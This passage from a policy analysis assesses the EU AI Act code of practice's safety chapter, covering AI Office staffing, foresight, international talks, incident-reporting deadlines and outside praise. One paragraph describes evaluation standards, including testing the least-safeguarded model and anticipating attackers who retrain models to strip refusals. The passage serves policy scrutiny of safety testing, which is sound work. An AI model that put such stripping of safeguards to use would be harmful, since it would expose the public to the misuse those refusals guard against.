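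Days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the unit had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Soares counted 38. Even if all 38 additional posts the Commission has proposed went to this unit, it would have about three-quarters of the staff the drafters wanted. In September 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site expected such a small team to act mainly on complaints and to be unable to check companies systematically. The August requests to more than 30 companies suggest that it can do somewhat more, but sending questions takes much less work than testing models.

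The shortage of expert staff affects the code directly. The drafters were asking for such staff, and they increased the need for them by replacing fixed rules with goals that each provider sets for itself.

The drafters asked for a foresight unit because of what they had seen while working with the AI Office. They praised its staff as exceptional but wrote that urgent deadlines took up all the staff's time, leaving it "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, whose expertise is useful, but the adviser's task is to support the testing and evaluation of models, not to look ahead.

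#### International work

The drafters expected companies' reports to give the AI Office unique information about how the companies manage risk, and they wanted the Office to use it in talks with other governments. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a pledge by the Commission's Virkkunen to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The EU also backed a Finnish-Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. How far the AI Office draws on companies' reports in these talks is not public, and its duty to protect trade secrets limits what it could share.

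### The best framework of its kind

The drafters were judging their own work, and "of its kind" leaves unclear what they were comparing it with. If they meant the safety policies companies had written for themselves, they had a strong case. A company can change its own policy whenever it likes and decide for itself whether it has complied. Under the code, it has to report to a regulator and, with some exceptions, let outsiders test its models.

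The chapter is also unusually specific about what a serious test requires. Evaluators need access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and the code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. They must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. For example, if a criminal group could retrain a model to remove its refusals, a test that stops when the model refuses does not meet this standard.

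The rules on incident reporting are similarly detailed. A signatory has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a hard test for such rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. OpenAI may still have kept its commitment, since a company can publish a post before its five-day reporting deadline. But the episode shows that a reporting deadline cannot replace officials who follow events themselves, which is close to the drafters' point about foresight.

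Outside assessments of the chapter were mostly favourable, though more modest than the drafters' own. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. It described the chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations elsewhere. Clarity and influence are real achievements, but they don't by themselves make the chapter the best possible standard. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk called the chapter "very comprehensive" and stressed that leading laboratories had signed it.

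Some of the praise came from organisations that had helped with the text. One was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society. Its paper *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the wider coverage of risks and the external evaluations, though the group was partly approving the results of its own advice.

The code's practical use is better evidence in its favour than praise. In August 2025 METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, released a template that companies can adapt for their own safety frameworks. The template drew primarily on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on companies' existing policies. METR had based an earlier version on the code's third draft, so the drafters' work was influencing practice before they finished it. But METR said the template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

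The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Act's negotiators, who criticised the drafts, compared them instead with what the law and fundamental rights required. By that measure, a text could lead the world and still be too weak. The drafters could claim to have improved on what existed, but that doesn't show that they got as much as the Act allowed.

The drafters' hope that the chapter would be "a starting point for global standards" received some unexpected support in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and asked for third-party evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025. That overstates what the Act requires, because the requirement to use outside evaluators is in the voluntary code. But Amodei was asking for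 something similar to a requirement that industry bodies had fought in the spring of 2025.
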